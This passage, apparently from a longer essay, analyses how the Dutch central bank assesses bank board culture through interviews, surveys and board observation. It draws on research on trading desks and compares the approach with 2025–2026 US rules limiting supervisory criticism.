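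DNB also tries to reduce the fear by examining groups rather than individuals and, as Smeehuijzen and colleagues report, by avoiding formal enforcement tools in this work because the threat of them would damage trust. The focus on groups is only partly reassuring, since a board has one chief executive and everyone will know whom a finding about dominance refers to. DNB also can't honestly promise complete secrecy between departments, because a supervisor who learns that a director is endangering a bank has to act on it. Assessors can at most tell the board at the kick-off exactly what they will pass on, and to whom.

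Selecting institutions by risk makes the problem worse. According to DNB, trust at the start of an examination depends partly on the institution's earlier experience of supervision. An institution that DNB has recently fined is therefore likely to be less frank, and its record also makes it more likely to be selected.

DNB says that in most cases it gets the openness it needs, and that people are often surprised at how much they have told its interviewers. The bankers interviewed by Conley and colleagues were more divided. One found the examination painful in places but very useful, while others doubted that DNB really has no ideal culture in mind. The interviews don't show which reaction is more common, because only ten of the 25 interviewees represented supervised institutions and several bankers declined to take part.

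Openness at the kick-off also has a drawback, since a board that knows what the specialists suspect can prepare its answers and behave well while the specialists are watching. It has much less control over evidence about a past decision, because the minutes and board papers already exist.

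## Gathering evidence: documents, interviews, surveys and watching the board

After choosing a decision to reconstruct, DNB gathers evidence with five tools: documents, written self-assessments by board members, interviews, employee surveys and observation of a board meeting. It accepts a conclusion only if several tools support it, which researchers call triangulation. Each tool has its own weakness, such as tactful minutes or a nervous interviewee, but these weaknesses are unlikely to mislead assessors in the same direction.

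Combining these tools gives less protection than it seems to, because they are not independent. Assessors draw interview questions from the documents and self-assessments, and they often observe the board late, when they have already formed a view. An early suspicion can shape the evidence from every tool, so assessors should record how they obtained each piece. For example, one director mentioning the chief executive's temper unprompted is stronger evidence than three directors confirming it when asked.

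### Minutes and board papers

For the key decision, DNB asks for the board minutes and the analyses the directors received, such as scenario plans. It also collects information on the directors' expertise, independence and available time. Assessors can use these papers to work out who attended, what alternatives the board saw and which risks it knew about. If the papers for a takeover include a scenario in which the bank loses money, and the minutes don't mention it, the assessors can ask each director what the board thought of that scenario.

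Minutes are misleading mainly because they leave things out. The bank writes them and the directors approve them, and a secretary may record a decision but not the argument that came before it. A record that the board discussed and approved a purchase could describe an hour of argument or quick agreement. Directors also know that a supervisor may read the minutes, so a board may record an objection that nobody pressed very hard. Documents are better evidence of what the board knew than of how its members treated one another.

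### Self-assessments by board members

Before the interviews, each board member fills in a questionnaire about the board's decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics, and about how reflective and socially skilled its members are. DNB looks for problems that several members mention and adds them to the interview topics. The questionnaire also gives members an idea of what the examination will be like.

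Some directors struggle to answer. A few have referred DNB to their CVs or written back that they don't understand the questions. DNB generally insists on an answer. It thinks many directors rose through technical ability and aren't used to reflecting on how a board works. That may be true, but a director might also hesitate to criticize a colleague in writing to an authority that can block appointments. An evasive answer is therefore only weak evidence that a director lacks self-knowledge.

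Directors complete the form without an assessor present, so they can also rate themselves too generously or agree on their answers beforehand. Disagreement among them is often the most informative result. If the chief executive thinks everyone speaks freely and four colleagues think otherwise, at least one of them has misread the board, and the assessors know to ask about it next.

### What interviewers ask, and why one board kept saying "respect"

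DNB treats the interview as the core of its method. An interviewer can explore beliefs and motives, watch how a person reacts, and be sure nobody else is helping with the answers. At banks and insurers, DNB interviews members of both boards as well as staff, sometimes including people in the control functions. The interviews are semi-structured, so interviewers prepare questions but may follow up on anything unexpected. They keep verbatim notes to analyse the wording later.

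The interviewers look at the key decision from three perspectives. The first is behaviour, which covers what the interviewee and the rest of the board did and how the board reached its decision. Here the interviewers separate each person's formal role from their informal one. For example, the finance director may be formally responsible for testing the price of an acquisition, but may have spent the meeting helping the chief executive persuade the others.

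The second perspective is what drives the behaviour, namely the group dynamics and mindsets in the lower layers of DNB's iceberg. DNB's approach here resembles the critical incident technique, which Flanagan described in 1954. The interviewer asks someone to describe a particular event that helped or harmed the work, and looks for the causes in the details.

Interviewers also listen for emotion and repeated words. During one examination, board members often used the word "respect". The interviewers asked every member what it meant and why it came up so often. They concluded that the members were still getting to know each other and were being polite, as new teams tend to be before they begin to disagree openly. DNB judged this politeness to be a risk because it kept members from criticising one another plainly.

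The example shows how a small clue can lead to a finding about the whole group, and asking every member was a sensible check. But directors who argue hard without insulting each other could also favour the word "respect", so the word alone doesn't show which kind of board this is. Assessors need specific incidents, so they should ask who last told a colleague that a plan was wrong and what happened afterwards. If the members can describe several such occasions and the minutes confirm them, the assessors should drop the idea that politeness is suppressing criticism.

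The third perspective is how people interpret what happens in the boardroom, including which behaviour they consider important and which they hardly notice. Interviewers press people on contradictions between what they say and do, and between the bank's policy and its actions, to get past the answers that interviewees think a supervisor wants to hear. If a director calls the chief risk officer indispensable, the interviewer can ask why the officer received the takeover papers only the night before.

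These methods depend heavily on perception, so some people object that the findings are subjective. DNB replies that perceptions guide behaviour whether or not they are correct. If directors believe that the chief executive punishes dissent, they will keep quiet even if the chief executive would have welcomed it. This is a good reason to collect perceptions, but it doesn't make them reliable accounts of past events, because directors forget, defend themselves and settle old scores. Non-verbal signs are a poor guide too, since an honest director may look uneasy just because the question is awkward.

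### Employee surveys

DNB can send employees at every level a survey with open questions and statements to agree or disagree with, such as "Leaders and managers behave according to the core values of the organisation." A survey covers far more people than interviews can, and assessors can compare answers across departments. DNB considers it best suited to values and norms that people can observe, so assessors rely on interviews to explore deeper assumptions.

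A survey can show that one department is much less happy with its managers than another, but it seldom shows why. Employees who are afraid may give safe answers, so the most intimidated department doesn't always get the worst score. Employees may also give an answer because they know it is the right one, particularly to questions about rules. Most employees have never seen the board at work, so their view of it comes from its decisions and from rumour.

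### Watching a board meeting

Two assessors attend the meeting. They concentrate on how the directors deal with a proposed loan or takeover, and aren't specifically interested in whether it is a good idea. DNB has them observe how often and how long each member speaks, what effect the comments have, members' facial expressions and posture, and how they listen to each other. They also watch whom the chair allows to speak and who doesn't get a turn. They try to identify the informal leader, the person with the most influence on the discussion, who may not be the chair or the chief executive.

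DNB has sometimes seen one or two people dominate a board meeting while the others hardly spoke, or a board approve decisions with very little discussion. The most useful thing to record is how others respond when somebody disagrees. The chair may invite more comments, a colleague may make a joke and change the subject, or the proposal may come back with different terms. Counting speaking time would miss these differences, and would understate the influence of a risk officer who speaks once and stops a bad purchase.

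DNB accepts that board observation is controversial and that one meeting "isn't enough to draw major conclusions". It uses the observation as additional evidence, often late in the examination, and finds that it tends to strengthen the conclusions drawn from its other tools. But by that stage the observers have firm expectations, which may affect what they notice. It would help if one of the two observers had not taken part in the interviews and wrote down an impression before talking to the other.

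The bigger worry is that directors behave differently when supervisors are present. Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, had doubted that an observation would work, but DNB quotes him telling a Dutch magazine that "within a few minutes it was a totally normal meeting". The head of a supervised company has reason to be polite about its supervisor in public, so confidential interviews are a better source on this point.

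Conley and colleagues promised confidentiality to their 25 interviewees, who were DNB staff, executives at supervised institutions, and advisers such as lawyers and headhunters. The researchers sent invitations widely and interviewed everyone who accepted, so the sample isn't random and they don't estimate how common each opinion is. The interviews averaged about an hour and were all in English, a foreign language for the Dutch interviewees. DNB refused permission to quote its staff, so the researchers quote the bankers but mostly paraphrase the supervisors.

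Several bankers thought it impossible to fake a board meeting. One said that his board had agreed to be on its best behaviour, but that after five minutes its members stopped noticing the observers. Another told the supervisors that his bank's well-behaved chief executive might have been acting. He recalled them replying that "a real macho CEO can only do that for half an hour", and that this meeting had lasted three hours.

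Others described meetings that were staged differently. One chief executive told his directors during an observed meeting that they were "acting weird", and said that if DNB drew its conclusions from this, it was "a completely bizarre experiment". His board settled its disagreements beforehand because he feared the supervisors would see them as dysfunction. Conley and colleagues find this fear odd, since DNB regards open debate as healthy. A consultant reported that clients postponed sensitive subjects until a meeting DNB would not attend.

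Both accounts can be true. Directors may soon forget to watch their manners, but they can still plan the agenda in advance and move a contentious item to a meeting that won't be observed. Observation is therefore better evidence of how directors treat each other on ordinary business than of how they handle a serious dispute. Supervisors also learn something important if a chief executive humiliates a colleague in front of them, but they learn little from an hour of courtesy.

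Conley and colleagues suggest observing meetings more often and checking the results against interviews with people lower in the hierarchy. Assessors could also compare the agenda of the observed meeting with those of the meetings just before and after it. If the board had planned to discuss a troubled subsidiary but moved the item at short notice, the assessors should ask why.

### The complaint that assessors stop at the top

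Some of the people Conley and colleagues interviewed thought DNB looked at too few layers of the bank. One said the assessors had "stopped at board minus one", the level just below the board. A former DNB supervisor similarly said the assessors paid too little attention to how culture passes down through the bank. One banker thought middle managers were the people who really change a bank, because they face both pressure from above and new attitudes from below. Another wanted to give the assessors three months in the bank with no instructions, much as an anthropologist would work.

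DNB starts at the top because a board makes the decisions with the largest consequences, and because leaders influence staff through their example and what they reward. The board is the right place to look when the question is about a risky takeover. Starting there is less convincing for misconduct on a trading floor, where the board may sincerely disapprove of such conduct and not know it is happening. DNB can examine a single desk, but its small team can't examine many, let alone spend three months at each bank.

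*Banking on Team Ethics* (Scholten, 2018), a Leiden dissertation, studies this lower level. Scholten had been a supervisor on DNB's behaviour and culture team, and DNB sponsored the research, so she had access to material that outsiders never see. She gives the example of Kweku Adoboli, a trader convicted of fraud in 2012 after losing $2.3 billion at the Swiss bank UBS. Colleagues brought him their mistakes to fix. One later told the *Financial Times*, "We didn't know how he did it, but we didn't want to know." Scholten accepts that Adoboli deserved punishment but doubts that punishing him alone would prevent the next case.

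### What banks' own records reveal about teams

A supervisor could save a lot of work if banks already knew which of their teams were in trouble. Scholten tested whether two large banks, which she calls A and B, had this knowledge, and found little that a supervisor could rely on.

Bank A had more than 50,000 employees and over 5,000 open legal matters in 2015. Its litigation report analysed 18 misconduct cases that made up most of its legal risk, and listed 14 findings. Scholten sorted these findings by what they explained. Nine described the misconduct, for example as "misselling", without explaining it. Four were conditions that had allowed it to happen or continue, such as inadequate controls. Only one, a conflict of interest, was a possible reason why people in a team behaved as they did.

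This is limited evidence, because the bank's legal and control staff wrote the report to tell senior managers how the cases stood and had no particular reason to discuss team psychology. Scholten's second source is stronger evidence. Bank A had interviewed 27 people about one fraudulent trading scheme, and it presented this investigation to DNB as its best attempt to include culture. On average, two of the 19 questions in an interview concerned the climate in the team. Interviewees raised the subject in about four answers, and the investigators followed up on one of them. Scholten classified the material herself, but she counted generously, including a whole paragraph if any part of it touched on the team.

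DNB then asked bank A to analyse the causes of its misconduct again, this time with attention to teams, and explained what it meant by attention to teams. The bank reviewed ten cases. According to Scholten, its report opened by calling them "sporadic individual failures" that did not suggest a problem across the bank. It then listed 65 observations and examples, grouped into seven "culture patterns". By her count, two of the seven described the misconduct itself, three described conditions that had allowed it, and two concerned causes within teams. A bank facing lawsuits has good reason to deny a wider problem in writing, so the explanation it gives a supervisor may be written to protect it in court.

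At bank B, the supervisors wanted figures on behaviour at trading desks that both the bank and DNB considered high-risk. They would have accepted almost any data, including breaches of trading limits, near misses and incidents. They asked six times in eleven weeks, by email, by telephone and in meetings, and approached four different people. The bank said that nobody had reported any incidents, but never produced the data. Scholten concludes that the bank was unable to produce it, but her evidence doesn't rule out that it was unwilling.

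Supervisors can also be reluctant to share information. When Scholten wanted to read bank A's litigation report, the DNB colleagues who supervised the bank let her see it for one day on their premises and did not let her copy it.

### An assessment of two trading desks

Scholten and her colleagues next examined two of bank B's desks directly. Each desk had seven traders, and both traded the same kind of product in the same building under the same senior managers. The assessors read documents on the desks' staffing, pay and code of conduct, and held 15 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with the traders, their managers, and risk and compliance staff. Two observers also watched each desk at work for an hour, one of them a DNB specialist who had no other part in the assessment.

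They looked for three features that psychological research links to misconduct: a harmful way of dealing with errors, resentment over unequal rewards, and little attention to the moral side of the work. Scholten also sent a survey of 27 statements to 43 employees at six desks, including these two, and 32 replied. The table compares the results for the two desks her team examined in person. Survey scores run from 1 to 9, and lower scores suggest more risk.

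| | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonuses as a share of total pay | 14% | 4% |
| Observers' impression | Loud, friendly, close-knit | Quiet, impersonal |
| Response to errors, from interviews | Blame and punishment | Sympathy, but little learning |
| Survey: awareness of rules | 8.4 | 7.3 |
| Survey: fairness of rewards | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Survey: fairness of leadership | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Scholten judged desk A the riskier of the two, mainly because of the interviews. Its head said he would like employees to thank him and bow their heads when he pointed out an error. One interviewee described public reprimands, which give traders a reason to hide their mistakes. When Scholten presented the results, a senior manager recognised the pattern but had considered the desk head a "high potential leader" who only needed some coaching.

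The interviews also revealed facts that six requests for data had not. Managers described excessive spending at desk A on dinners and champagne. One manager still checked the desk head's expenses every six months, and management had placed a trusted senior trader beside him as "the conscience of the desk". Managers had therefore been tracking behaviour at the desk, although the bank had given the supervisors nothing about it. These accounts support Scholten's rating of desk A, but they aren't an independent test of it, because the assessors based the rating on the same interviews.

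Some of the other evidence is weaker. Scholten found "moral neglect" at both desks partly because the traders said so little about ethics, even when interviewers asked. But traders who had thought a great deal about ethics might also prefer not to discuss it with a supervisor. At desk A, the observers noticed loud laughter and a "bad attitude" poster, and Scholten suggests that the desk's closeness and masculinity may have reinforced the neglect. But many harmless teams are also loud and close. Observers can use an hour at a desk to decide what to ask about, but they can't establish from it that friendship has made traders careless.

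Scholten thinks the survey agrees with the closer examination because desk A scored lower on the fairness of rewards and of leadership. The agreement is weak. Six people replied from desk A and five from desk B, too few for a statistical test, and the gap of 0.6 points could easily be due to chance. Interviewers had found no sign of resentment over rewards at either desk. When comparing the two methods, Scholten does not discuss the survey's scores on errors, although blame for errors was one of the main findings at desk A.

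All six desks scored high on rules, and desk A, which had a history of excessive expenses, scored higher than desk B. A supervisor who had asked only whether traders knew and valued the rules would have worried about the wrong desk.

Scholten states that neither method has yet been shown to predict misconduct. Testing this would require records of what each team did over the following years, which bank B did not supply.

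### Lighter methods

Close examination takes a lot of staff time. The 15 interviews at bank B, each with two interviewers, took between 30 and 45 hours of staff time before anyone had analysed the notes, and they covered only two desks. Most supervisors choose less demanding methods. In *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*, Raaijmakers classifies methods by whether supervisors visit the bank or work from a distance, and by whether they study formal influences on behaviour, such as reporting lines and pay, or informal ones, such as relationships and beliefs. She finds that most supervisory work is done from a distance and concerns formal influences. DNB visits the bank and studies informal influences, which is the most demanding combination.

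Two of the lighter methods, self-assessments and surveys, try to cover the informal side of risk culture. Australia's prudential regulator has required banks to assess themselves, and the Financial Services Culture Board in Britain has run industry-wide surveys. Supervisors can also build indicators from data that banks already report, which requires no visit.

A bank-wide self-assessment moves most of the work from the supervisor to the bank, so a small authority can cover many institutions at once. It may also make a board discuss subjects it would otherwise avoid. But the bank decides what to look for and how to describe it, and bank A's report on its ten cases shows how lawyers' concerns can affect the result. Supervisors can get more from a self-assessment by checking it against other evidence. If a bank reports that staff speak up freely, supervisors can interview a dozen people from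 one department and see whether they agree.

In an industry-wide survey, staff at many banks answer the same questions, so supervisors can compare banks and track changes from year to year. DNB's examinations are poorly suited to this because each has its own central question. However, a bank-wide average can hide the teams that matter most. In Scholten's survey, desk B scored 6.5 on the fairness of rewards, while two other desks in the same division scored 2.6 and 2.9. A survey can show such differences only if it records which team each answer came from, and in a team of seven that may make respondents identifiable.

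Raaijmakers wants supervisors to do more on-site work because she thinks it is almost impossible to assess informal influences from policies and frameworks alone. She led DNB's programme and later ran behavioural risk management at the Dutch bank ING, so she is defending a method she helped to create. Scholten's experience at banks A and B supports her, though two banks are a small sample. Raaijmakers also recommends machine-learning tools that search audit reports, accounts and the digital traces of employees' daily work for signs of risk. These tools could cover many more teams than interviewers can, but only if banks keep usable records and hand them over, which bank B did not do.

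Scholten suggests surveying every desk for a first impression, then visiting those with worrying scores. This is a reasonable way to divide a small team's time, as long as the assessors also visit a few desks that scored well. Otherwise they would miss teams whose members were too frightened or too loyal to answer honestly.

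## Turning findings into a rating and getting the bank to act on it

After the interviews and the board observation, assessors decide which behaviours they noticed are habits, whether those habits endanger the bank, and how hard to press for change. DNB reaches its judgement in five steps and expresses it as red, orange or green. The colour determines how its supervisors approach the board.

### From individual notes to a final judgement

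Each interviewer first works alone, sorting their findings under decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics. They look for recurring behaviour and mark each pattern as a strength or a risk. Working alone helps to preserve the observations of junior members, who might drop them after hearing a senior colleague's opinion.

In the second step, the team compares these individual lists and agrees on a description of how the board behaves, what good and bad effects this has, and what explains it. Here the team applies DNB's rule that several tools must support a conclusion. For example, if two directors say in interviews that the chief executive punishes dissent, the team has only a lead. The team can treat it as a pattern if other directors hint at the same thing in their self-assessments, and the minutes of the key decision contain no objection even though the risk department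 had written one.

DNB doesn't specify how many tools "several" means, and the number matters a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five tools detects a real problem seven times in ten, wrongly suggests one at a healthy board two times in ten, and errs independently of the others. If two tools are enough, assessors will find 97% of real problems but also fault 26% of healthy boards, compared with 20% for a single tool. If they require three, they will find 84% of real problems and fault only 6% of healthy boards. In practice the tools influence one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than these figures suggest. A team should at least decide how many tools have to agree before it looks at the evidence.

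In the third step, supervisors from outside the team question its observations and how it has grouped them into patterns. Some are regular supervisors who took no part in the examination, and others come from the AFM, the Dutch markets authority. DNB holds several of these challenge sessions in each examination because it accepts that a supervisor's training, career and personal life affect how they interpret behaviour. For example, a psychologist might interpret a short discussion as a sign of fear, while a former banker would recognise that the item was routine.

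In the fourth step, the team settles on a colour, and outsiders challenge that too. This last round is useful because a team can be right about a pattern and still exaggerate its danger. However, all the challengers are supervisors, and they depend on the evidence the team presents. It would help to give one of them the full interview notes and the job of arguing that the board is sound.

### Red, orange and green

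DNB attaches a timetable, an attitude and a way of behaving to each colour.

| | Red | Orange | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the bank has to change | Soon | In the medium term | No change needed in the medium term |
| Supervisors' attitude | Healthy suspicion | Educate and direct | Trust |
| Main approach | Formal action, pressure and, if necessary, force | Explain what DNB expects and confront the board with the risks | Confirm what works and agree how to maintain it |

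DNB describes red in two different ways. It rates a board red if the board cannot question its own beliefs and doesn't recognise that its behaviour is risky. But it also uses red for risks that have already caused major financial problems, and orange for serious risks that usually have not, including risks that the board doesn't see. A profitable bank whose board denies a serious problem could therefore be rated either red or orange.

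The ambiguity matters because a board may be right to deny a problem. If denial counts towards a red rating, a board that correctly rejects a finding will get a worse rating, and nothing it says can count against the finding. Assessors can avoid this by recording the seriousness of the risk separately from the board's reaction. They should also check the board's objections as they would any other evidence.

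### Two banks with the same symptoms

An example from DNB's 2023 review shows why the team has to explain a pattern before rating it. DNB examined two banks because their senior managers worked together badly. Both banks made decisions slowly, did not involve the second line (risk and compliance staff) enough in key decisions, and had not properly dealt with integrity failings DNB had already identified. At both, the directors had split into hostile subgroups, and relations between the executives and the supervisory board were poor.

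An assessor who stopped there would have written nearly the same report on both banks. At the level of mindset, DNB found that directors at both banks disagreed fundamentally about what kind of organisation the bank was. They fought over particular projects and appointments instead of discussing this disagreement openly, and people with similar views banded together.

But the underlying disagreements differed. At one bank, the directors disagreed about why the bank existed, and so about how much weight the business should have against the control functions. At the other, they disagreed about whether loyal, long-serving managers or newcomers with fresh ideas should lead the bank into its new strategy.

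DNB has not published a colour for either bank, but its criteria give some idea of how a team would choose one. The delays put profitability at risk, which rules out green. The unresolved integrity failings count towards red because both banks already knew about them, but DNB describes a threat to the banks' finances and no major loss, which counts against red. Orange would be reasonable if the directors accepted that their conflict was causing the delays and began to deal with the failings. If each camp only blamed the other, the criteria would point to red.

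There is also a case for rating the first bank more severely. If the business side won its argument, the bank would weaken the staff who are meant to prevent integrity failings. The second bank's dispute over appointments was less directly related to risk-taking.

The remedies differ as well. The first bank's directors have to decide, with the risk and compliance staff present, what the role of those staff is. At the second bank, long-serving managers probably feel threatened, and the supervisory board could start by agreeing on what the new strategy requires of a leader. Sending papers to the second line earlier would be sensible at both banks but would not resolve either conflict.

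### What the assessments found in total

DNB's 2015 book has a table of 54 assessments (52 according to the text): 20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and six at trust offices. More than half of the boards had serious cultural problems. DNB found dominant chief executives, "herd behaviour" that led to risky decisions and financial losses, and boards that learned little because they never examined their own conduct.

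These results are hard to reconcile with Conley and colleagues' interviews, which suggested that most examinations were fairly uneventful and found few serious problems that needed major remedies. One possible explanation is that DNB counts a problem as serious even if a few conversations are enough to deal with it, as they may be for a board rated orange. Outsiders can't tell how many boards were in real danger without knowing how many received each colour.

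The 2023 review covers 19 banks that DNB had examined since 2015. About half had too favourable a view of their own risk culture. Managers at one of them thought they were "invincible" at risk management and saw little reason to look for improvements. These banks often consulted the second line too late or expected it to help the business side get deals done. DNB also saw less critical discussion with control functions at these banks than at the others. These findings are a good reason not to rely on a bank's assessment of itself.

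Assessors can also use the review's other results for comparison. More than half of the banks had low group cohesion, meaning that directors felt little connection with one another and shared little information. Almost a third had difficulty handling disagreements within the executive board or between the two boards. At about half of the banks, employees saw senior managers as good role models.

DNB also reports progress since 2015, including better preparation of decisions and more reflection by boards. DNB researchers Ingeborg Rademakers and Melanie de Waal, who wrote the review, said in a summary that managers still too often fall back on a "short-term 'action reflex'", a habit of fixing symptoms quickly. The comparison over time is rough because the earlier group included insurers and pension funds, and nine of the 19 later banks were foreign. DNB also warns that it can compare institutions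 only to a limited extent because it tailors each examination.

### Persuading a board to change

To get a bank to change, DNB relies more on what it calls a "challenging dialogue" than on letters and reports. In a feedback session, the assessors tell the board what works and what is risky, describe the behaviour they expect, and require the board to take measures, which they then monitor. DNB follows the management writer John Kotter, who argued that people change more readily when they see and feel a problem than when they read an analysis of it. For example, telling a chief executive that he spoke for 40 minutes of an hour-long meeting may have more effect than a written paragraph about his dominance.

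The assessors want the board to question its assumptions as well as its actions. DNB gives the example of an executive board that responds to poor results by investing in different portfolios but keeps the same business model, which may be the real problem. DNB calls this single-loop learning, a term from the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön for changing actions but not the beliefs behind them. Double-loop learning changes the beliefs too.

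In 2023, DNB acknowledged some drawbacks of confrontation. It found that open dialogue sometimes conflicts with the need to send a clear message. It also thought that supervisors might be reinforcing the action reflex through their detailed questions and the measures they require. A bank that has to answer thirty points within three months will probably look for thirty quick fixes. Supervisors who want a board to reflect should ask it to explain the problem before asking for a plan, as DNB has done at several banks.

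DNB backs up the dialogue with follow-up visits. Its staff told Conley and colleagues that the ability to return repeatedly is one of their main sources of influence, because a bank eventually realises that they are serious. One board member reacted to the findings with open anger, but two years later the bank had made the proposed changes. In another case, DNB found little change and lasting resentment when it followed up.

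Two banks that DNB examined several times improved only partly. Both initially lacked self-reflection and tended to blame outsiders for their problems. DNB recommended that their leaders set a better example, invite feedback from staff and look for causes before choosing solutions. One bank later held sessions on how its two boards had behaved when problems arose, but many of its people still felt misunderstood by the outside world, especially the supervisor. The other paid more attention to causes but still focused on tasks and short-term results. Both banks had also changed their structure and leadership repeatedly, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to DNB.

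Replacing directors is a more drastic remedy. Conley and colleagues heard about a dysfunctional chief executive whom DNB persuaded to leave. He later thanked DNB, because he had realised he was wrong for the job but hadn't found a graceful way out. But replacing people often fails to fix a group. According to DNB, supervisory boards tend to respond to a conflict among executives by replacing one or two of them. The remaining directors then feel absolved, everyone expects too much of the newcomers, and in most cases the problems return. Before asking for a resignation, assessors should therefore consider whether a successor would face the same pressures.

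Supervisors can also require a bank with a weakness to hold more capital. If a bank has to hold €7 billion and its supervisor imposes an add-on of €500 million, the bank has €500 million less to pay out to shareholders or use to support new lending until the supervisor removes the add-on. This gives shareholders a reason to press for change and gives the bank a larger cushion against losses in the meantime. But directors can't tell from an add-on what to do differently, and its size is partly arbitrary because nobody can calculate how much capital would offset the risk from a frightened board.

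An enforceable undertaking is more specific. The bank promises in writing to take certain steps, and the regulator can go to court if the bank breaks its promise. Australia's prudential regulator has used both instruments at ANZ, one of the country's largest banks. A court can easily establish whether a bank appointed a new risk officer by June, but it is harder to establish whether the directors listen to that officer. Lawyers will therefore prefer promises about procedures, and a bank may keep all of them without behaving differently, so the regulator also needs to examine the bank's behaviour later.

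The Dutch supervisor has formal powers too. In January 2025 De Nederlandsche Bank fined de Volksbank €15 million for failing to ensure the sound conduct of its business and €5 million for poor controls against money laundering. But it generally does not use such penalties in its behavioural work, and people in the sector disagree about whether that makes the programme too weak.

### Toothless or too strong

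Conley and colleagues found that bankers disagreed sharply about the programme. Some thought it was toothless because DNB didn't back its findings with sanctions. A senior executive at a large bank called the work crucial and thought DNB should first try to convince managers to change, then remove those who were unwilling or unable to. He suspected that few of his peers agreed.

More of the bankers thought DNB already had too much power, because they believed, despite DNB's denials, that its findings affected their "fit and proper" tests. One said that "every meeting with the DNB" was part of his test. A DNB supervisor said it was possible to request a new test of a director, but that this had never happened.

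A lawyer who advises bank boards thought the programme had improved them, and that supervisory boards now asked harder questions. But the lawyer also thought that almost none of this would have happened if directors hadn't believed their jobs might depend on it. DNB says this belief is wrong, but if the lawyer is right, DNB would lose influence by convincing directors of that. If DNB instead confirmed the belief, directors would have more reason to stage their meetings and guard their answers.

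The best solution is probably for DNB to publish a rule that it will pass a finding to the people who run the tests only in defined circumstances, such as when a director has concealed a serious risk or ignored repeated warnings. Directors would then know what they were risking by being frank, and the sanction would still be available in the worst cases.

Some of the people Conley and colleagues interviewed had doubts about the programme. One adviser to the banks saw "no evidence yet" that it worked, and attributed recent changes at two banks more to concern about public opinion than to the programme. Another worried that directors would stop judging their own culture and just ask DNB what it wanted. The researchers didn't set out to measure the programme's effect and drew no conclusion about it.

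### The objection that DNB has power without written standards

Even a supervisor that judges boards correctly may lack the authority to tell them how to behave. An in-house lawyer told Conley and colleagues, "If you want to change the law you have to go to The Hague", where the Dutch parliament sits. The lawyer thought that a supervisor makes law without democratic control when it turns a broad legal principle into its own detailed rules.

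The objection has some force. Dutch law requires "sound" operations but doesn't specify what makes a boardroom sound, and the reports in which DNB applies the standard are confidential. A bank therefore can't look up how DNB treated similar boards, as a lawyer would look up earlier judgments. Informal pressure makes this worse, because a bank can contest a fine in court but has much less to contest if a supervisor merely suggests that the chief executive consider leaving.

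Detailed standards would limit the discretion that DNB's critics object to, but the critics object to such standards too. Conley and colleagues point out that explicit rules on culture could themselves be regulation by stealth, beyond DNB's mandate and "dangerously undemocratic". The rules could also encourage banks to tick boxes.

DNB could reduce the problem by giving the board written reasons that connect each finding to a legal duty and a specific danger, letting the board reply before the team chooses a colour, and having someone outside the programme review disputed ratings. It could also publish more anonymous cases with their ratings, so that banks could see how it distinguishes orange from red.

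### How American regulators narrowed supervisory criticism

In the United States, regulators responded to similar complaints by limiting what examiners may criticise. In one of the early steps, the Federal Reserve dropped reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, *Regulatory Developments*). That October it told examiners to concentrate on significant threats to a bank's soundness and give less priority to faults in procedures and documents (Federal Reserve, *Supervision and Regulation Report*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said in a written statement that "anchoring our work in material financial risks" would strengthen the banking system (Fortune, 2025).

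In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, also put a similar approach into a binding rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). The rule took effect on 2 November, according to *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

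The rule covers two kinds of criticism. A "matter requiring attention" is a finding that examiners present to a bank's board and that the bank must correct. An "unsafe or unsound practice" is more serious and can lead to a legal order or a fine. For both, examiners must normally show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that this threatens material harm to its finances or a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Finances here means capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They can also act if material harm has already happened, and they can issue a matter requiring attention for a breach of banking law.

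The Federal Reserve didn't join the rule but has its own tests. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) set them out for its examiners in April. The table compares how probable future harm has to be under the rule and under the Fed's tests.

| | Matter requiring attention | Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice |
|---|---|---|
| OCC and FDIC | Material harm "could reasonably be expected" | Material harm is "likely" |
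| Federal Reserve | "Significant probability of significant harm" | "Abnormal probability of abnormal harm" |

Anything less serious becomes a "supervisory observation", which the bank is free to ignore. Under the OCC and FDIC rule, examiners may not ask for a plan in response to an observation or track what the bank does about it. They also can't turn an observation into a formal finding just because the bank has ignored it through several examinations, though they may consider the underlying facts when they rate the bank.

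These tests would exclude much of what DNB does. Suppose nobody contradicts the chief executive of a profitable bank. An American examiner could issue a formal finding if the board was about to buy a large lender without examining its loans. If no such purchase was planned, the examiner could probably only make an observation. DNB's orange category consists largely of serious risks that have not yet caused major financial problems, so many boards rated orange would probably receive only an observation too.

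The two approaches also differ on follow-up. DNB monitors banks for years because it expects people to relapse into old habits. Guynn and Williams tell examiners to close a finding as soon as the bank has fixed the fault, without testing whether the improvement lasts, and to issue a new finding if it doesn't. This works reasonably well for a faulty report but poorly for a board that has behaved openly for only three months and could still relapse.

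The changes also affect banks' general ratings. American examiners rate a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk under a system called CAMELS, after the components' initials. Guynn and Williams instruct Federal Reserve staff not to give management more weight than the other components. On 4 December 2026 the FFIEC (2026), the council through which the agencies coordinate their examinations, announced final revisions that tie the ratings more closely to material financial risk but keep the system's basic structure. Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'* describes earlier calls from some in the industry to go further by limiting downgrades and possibly abolishing the management rating.

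The Federal Reserve had already revised its separate ratings for the largest banking groups in late 2025. Campbell (2026) reported in *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* that by June 2026 the Federal Reserve considered roughly 80% of banks with more than $100 billion of assets well managed, a sharp rise from 2024. Because the criteria had changed, the rise is not good evidence that the banks were better run.

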